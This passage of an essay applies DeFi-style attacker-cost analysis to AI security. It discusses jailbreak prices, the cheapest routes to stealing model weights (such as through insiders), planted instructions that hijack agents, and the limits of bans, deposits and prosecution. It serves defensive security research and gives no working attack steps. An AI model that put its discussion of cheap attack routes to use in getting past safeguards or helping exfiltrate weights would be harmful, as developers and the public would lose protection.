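The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, reports in its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) that lone attackers and small cells still need little money. Many countries told FATF that knives and vehicles were replacing firearms.

These figures may be too low because they leave out the cost of preparation, as reports on DeFi attacks often do. The Washington Institute gives the example of al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa. The UN estimated that the attacks cost $50,000, but one operative alone had spent $6,000 on explosives training, and the two cells had more than ten members.

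The figures also show what attackers needed to spend, rather than the most they would have spent. A cell that carried out an attack for $8,000 might have raised $20,000 if necessary. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons with no prospect of a financial return, and it kept trying after repeated failures. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes the failure of its biological programme largely to a lack of specialised practical knowledge.

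A jailbreak costing $14,200 would have been no obstacle to a group like Aum. The danger would have depended mainly on whether the model could supply the knowledge the group lacked, which the price of a jailbreak doesn't measure. Bleek warns against generalising much from such an unusual case, but it shows that some terrorists can spend more than is typical.

States sometimes attack for money, as North Korea did when it stole from Bybit, according to the FBI, but they also attack for other reasons. The purpose of Stuxnet, for example, was sabotage. A state that wants a model's weights for military use may not care whether the theft is profitable, and one more operation may cost it little if it already owns the tools.

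The assumption that attackers want money is most plausible for agents that control a wallet. Even there, someone who plants instructions in an agent's inbox may want to spy on its owner rather than steal from them.

### When the prize has no price

A DeFi designer can often work out the most an attacker could take from the public ledger. The Mango attacker, for example, couldn't borrow more than Mango had available to lend. But the harm from a jailbreak may be measured in deaths, while the attacker spends dollars or hours.

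Converting deaths into dollars would not solve this problem, because it would measure the victims' loss, while the inequality depends on the attacker's gain. The two can differ even in an ordinary theft. Beanstalk's attacker kept less than half of what the protocol lost. Someone who wants to kill people may be willing to spend any amount, or an amount that nobody else can estimate. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues estimates the harm to society directly, so it doesn't require an estimate of what an attack is worth to the attacker, but it does require one of how long attackers would persist.

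Stolen weights are worth roughly no more to a thief than the cost of training an equivalent model, but only if the thief could train one. A spending limit caps the money a hijacker can take from an agent's wallet, but it doesn't cap the value of the messages the agent can read.

### What can replace a deposit?

Slashing works because the attacker deposits capital before the attack and the protocol can confiscate it automatically, given proof of the attack. AI developers instead rely on account bans, identity checks and the threat of prosecution.

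A banned user loses only the cost of getting another account. If a new account costs $20 (an invented figure) and the developer bans it after ten harmful requests, bans add $2 to the cost of each request, however dangerous the answers are. Slashing, by contrast, can take an amount comparable to the value of the attack. Gleave's suggestion of a minimum deposit for new accounts would make bans more like slashing, but a deposit large enough to deter a well-funded group would also deter ordinary customers. If the developer kept banned users' deposits, honest users banned by mistake would lose money.

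Identity checks make an account harder to replace and can link it to a person the police can find. They are less useful for spotting an attacker beforehand. Banks check their customers' identities, yet FATF found that racially motivated attackers, most of whom fund their own attacks, often give few or no financial warning signs. Investigators usually find the useful information only after an attack. An attacker can also use someone else's identity, in which case the punishment falls on the wrong person, as slashing would have after the theft of the Ronin validators' keys.

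Prosecution can hurt an attacker far more than losing any deposit, but the penalty is uncertain. If someone thinks there is a 2% chance of a punishment they would pay $1 million to avoid, the threat adds $20,000 to the expected cost of the attack. Courts can also disagree about what counts as a crime, as they did over Mango Markets. Intelligence officers working from their own country are mostly out of reach, and the threat of prosecution doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die.

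In AI security, the closest equivalent to a deposit may be what an insider stands to lose. An employee who uses their access to copy the weights risks their career and possibly prison, and the company already knows who they are. The threat of punishment may therefore work best against insiders, who need almost no money to attack. It still depends on the company finding out that someone copied the weights and who did it.

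### Unknown attacks and Herley's argument

A lower bound on attacker cost has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that a break-in proves a system is insecure, but years without one don't prove it is secure, because a break-in could still happen later. Observation therefore can't refute the claim that a system is insecure unless the claim includes a deadline. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

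The same applies to a claim that some protection is necessary. Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without the protection, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks give people reasons to add protections, but no observation can show that they should remove one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to organisations, where managers are easily persuaded that another control will help, so controls accumulate.

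Treating a sufficient defence as necessary can lead to impossible demands. For example, using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one from exposing the others. But users who treat this as necessary for 100 accounts with strong random passwords have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

One advantage of a lower bound on attacker cost, in Herley's terms, is that it can be proved wrong. If a developer claims that no attack of a given type costs less than $14,200, one that succeeds for $5,000 refutes the claim. But a year without a theft can't refute the claim that a company needs a particular measure to keep out attackers with $10 million, because removing the measure might still have led to a theft later. RAND's lists of measures for each security level include many claims of this kind, which may be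 one reason its experts found it hard to agree on the higher levels.

Herley finds a similar difference among the assumptions behind mathematical proofs of security. A successful attack will reveal that a designer was wrong to assume attackers *cannot* do something, but no observation will reveal that the designer was wrong to assume they *can*. The same is true of an attacker's budget. A better-funded attacker may expose an estimate that is too low, but a developer whose estimate is too high may waste money on protection indefinitely without finding out.

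Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. For example, a developer could predict that customers with a new filter will suffer fewer hijackings over six months than similar customers without it. If attacks occur and both groups suffer hijackings at the same rate, the prediction was wrong.

### Replies to Herley

In a later paper, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot criticised security researchers more broadly for relying on claims that nobody can refute. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, replied that requiring claims to be refutable comes from an outdated philosophy of science. Biologists and sociologists rarely work with statements that a single observation can overturn. They look for mechanisms and compare different kinds of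 evidence. Spring and colleagues recommended what they call structured observation, which includes case studies and natural experiments as well as controlled trials.

The basic asymmetry remains despite their reply, since no case study can show that a break-in will never happen. But the reply is a good reason not to dismiss evidence that falls short of proof. When testers spend 1,700 hours on a system without finding a universal jailbreak, the result should increase a developer's confidence, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

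*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) accepts that no guarantee is final but argues that researchers can use counterexamples to improve guarantees. They look for a flaw that their methods missed, repair both the system and the method, and then look for another.

Blockchain designers and mathematicians don't know all the possible moves either. One of Böhme's examples is the protocol behind Bitcoin. Researchers had formally proved that it had two desirable properties, but those properties didn't stop participants from voting more than once or protect the record when the network split, so later designers had to add further requirements. Another example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, an attack called Spectre showed that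 secrets could leak through small differences in how long the processor took to run, which the proof hadn't considered.

### Why repairing flaws may not raise the price much

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, gave a statistical reason why attackers keep finding flaws. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear on average. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is ten times what the assumptions imply.)

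In this model, the defender does 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and still probably misses the bug the attacker found. Repairing bugs one at a time therefore barely increases the work needed to find another. The same could be true of jailbreaks if there are a great many unrelated ones. That would fit with the UK AI Security Institute finding a new one in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

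Anderson mentions two ways to avoid this problem. One repair might remove a whole class of bugs, or the designer might make the critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. Limits on outgoing data and fixed rules for an agent's actions take the second approach. A developer can check every way to bypass a narrow connection or a short list of rules much more easily than every way to phrase a request to a language model.

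### Damage that nobody can undo

Victims of monetary theft can sometimes recover their money or receive compensation. Mango's attacker returned part of the money, and OKEx reimbursed its customers after the attack on Ethereum Classic. A protocol's operators may also be able to suspend it while they repair a flaw.

A developer can't retrieve stolen weights, because it can't know how many copies exist. It can block a jailbreak or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, take the whole model offline, but users keep any answers they have already received. An agent's owner may be able to get a payment refunded, but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential message to a stranger.

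A shop that loses $500 to a thief can buy a better lock before the next attempt. But a developer whose model weights are stolen can't protect that model afterwards, so the thief can keep using it. When deciding how much a theft must cost the attacker, the developer should therefore compare that cost with the harm from every use of the stolen model, not just the first.

Reversing damage can also shift it to someone else. Binance replenished most of the affected assets, but replacing them didn't recover the stolen ones from the thief.

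### Who loses when protection fails?

Anderson found that bank fraud depended on who bore the burden of proof when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal. In the US, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

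Anderson concludes that problems are likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who would suffer if it failed. He cites the economist Hal Varian, who considered attacks that flood a website with traffic from many hijacked home computers. Varian argued that the computers' owners might pay $100 to protect themselves from viruses, but not even $1 to stop their machines from being used against Amazon or Microsoft.

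The developer of a jailbroken model is in a similar position, because the victims of a weapon or cyberattack are mostly other people. Suppose a $1 million improvement in safeguards would prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $500,000. The improvement is worthwhile for society, but a developer that considered only its own losses would not pay for it. Governments can change this calculation by making a jailbreak expensive for the developer too. When the US restricted Fable 5, Anthropic lost 18 days of business from the model.

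Incentives are better aligned for weights, since the developer loses an expensive asset if they are stolen. But it doesn't bear all the harm a thief might cause with them, so it may still spend too little on security. A government that could help may also have mixed motives. Anderson describes an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software. The agency could report the flaw to protect its own citizens or keep it secret to spy on foreigners, but it gets credit only for the spying.

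An owner who sets an agent's spending limit has a strong incentive to choose it carefully, because the money at risk is their own. But the owner depends on the developer to filter out planted instructions, and the developer may not have to pay when the filters fail. DeFi has the same problem: when attackers compromised Safe's software, Bybit was the one that lost $1.5 billion.

### What carries over from DeFi

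The most useful habit to take from DeFi, even where the inequality doesn't apply, is estimating the cost of the attacker's cheapest route. The thieves who stole Ronin's keys didn't need to break a cipher. Similarly, the cheapest way to get a model's weights may be through an employee, and the cheapest alternative to developing a new jailbreak may be to use a competitor's weaker model or an already published prompt.

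An estimate of what an attacker must spend should also account for resources the attacker can use without buying them. Beanstalk's attacker used a flash loan to borrow a billion dollars for a tiny fraction of that amount. Someone attacking an AI system might use stolen accounts, tools left over from earlier operations, or idle processors like those used for Eric Lu's factoring record. A developer could publish two estimates, one for an attacker who has to buy everything and one for an attacker who already has access to such resources.

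DeFi designers compare the cost of an attack with the value it puts at risk. AI developers can also set the two side by side, even if they are in different units. A $14,200 jailbreak is a serious obstacle to a bored teenager but a trivial one to a group planning mass murder, so readers need to know what the jailbreak would provide. If the harm is loss of life, the developer can report the cost in dollars and the harm in lives, without claiming that one exceeds the other.

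The figures need regular updates. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) holds that every security claim refers to a particular system and a particular model of the attacker, and that "all security claims have a lifetime". YieldBlox, for example, became much cheaper to attack when traders left one of its markets. An AI developer should repeat its tests when it changes the model or its safeguards, and when attackers get better tools.

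Public post-mortems are harder to write for AI because AI systems have no shared ledger, and confidentiality agreements stop many testers from describing what they found. A useful post-mortem would state how long the attack took, what it cost, how many attempts failed and what the attacker already had, without explaining how to repeat it. Such reports would provide the counterexamples that Böhme's approach needs and the case studies that Spring and colleagues recommend.

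### The case for using cost figures anyway

An attack doesn't have to be unprofitable to be out of reach. It is enough that the attacker can't afford it:

cost of the attack > attacker's budget

This condition doesn't depend on what the attacker wants, how much they would gain or whether they have a deposit to lose, so it avoids three of the assumptions that cause trouble for AI. It still requires a reliable lower bound on the cost of an attack and a realistic estimate of the attacker's budget.

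Many attackers have small budgets. Almost any of the cells in Oftedal's study could have afforded a $58 jailbreak, but $14,200 is more than the estimated cost of three quarters of their plots. Raising the price of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,200 could therefore stop some attackers, even though none of them would have calculated a profit. This protection fails if someone else publishes the jailbreak or if a cell can raise more money than it has needed before.

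A ranking can be useful even when the prices behind it are wrong. If a test underestimates the cost of jailbreaking every model by a factor of ten, the models stay in the same order, and a customer can still choose the most resistant one. The four models in FAR.AI's test stayed in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

The ranking can change if the errors differ between models. Opus 5 went from second most resistant of four models to least resistant when Gray Swan used a stronger attacker. A ranking is more trustworthy if several different attackers produce the same order.

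Passwords are easy to rank by how many guesses they withstand, but Herley argues that this doesn't show that people with stronger passwords suffer fewer thefts, because thieves may not be guessing. To check whether similar rankings of AI models predict real misuse, researchers could compare the rankings with reported incidents, adjusting for how many people use each model and how likely each developer is to report a problem.
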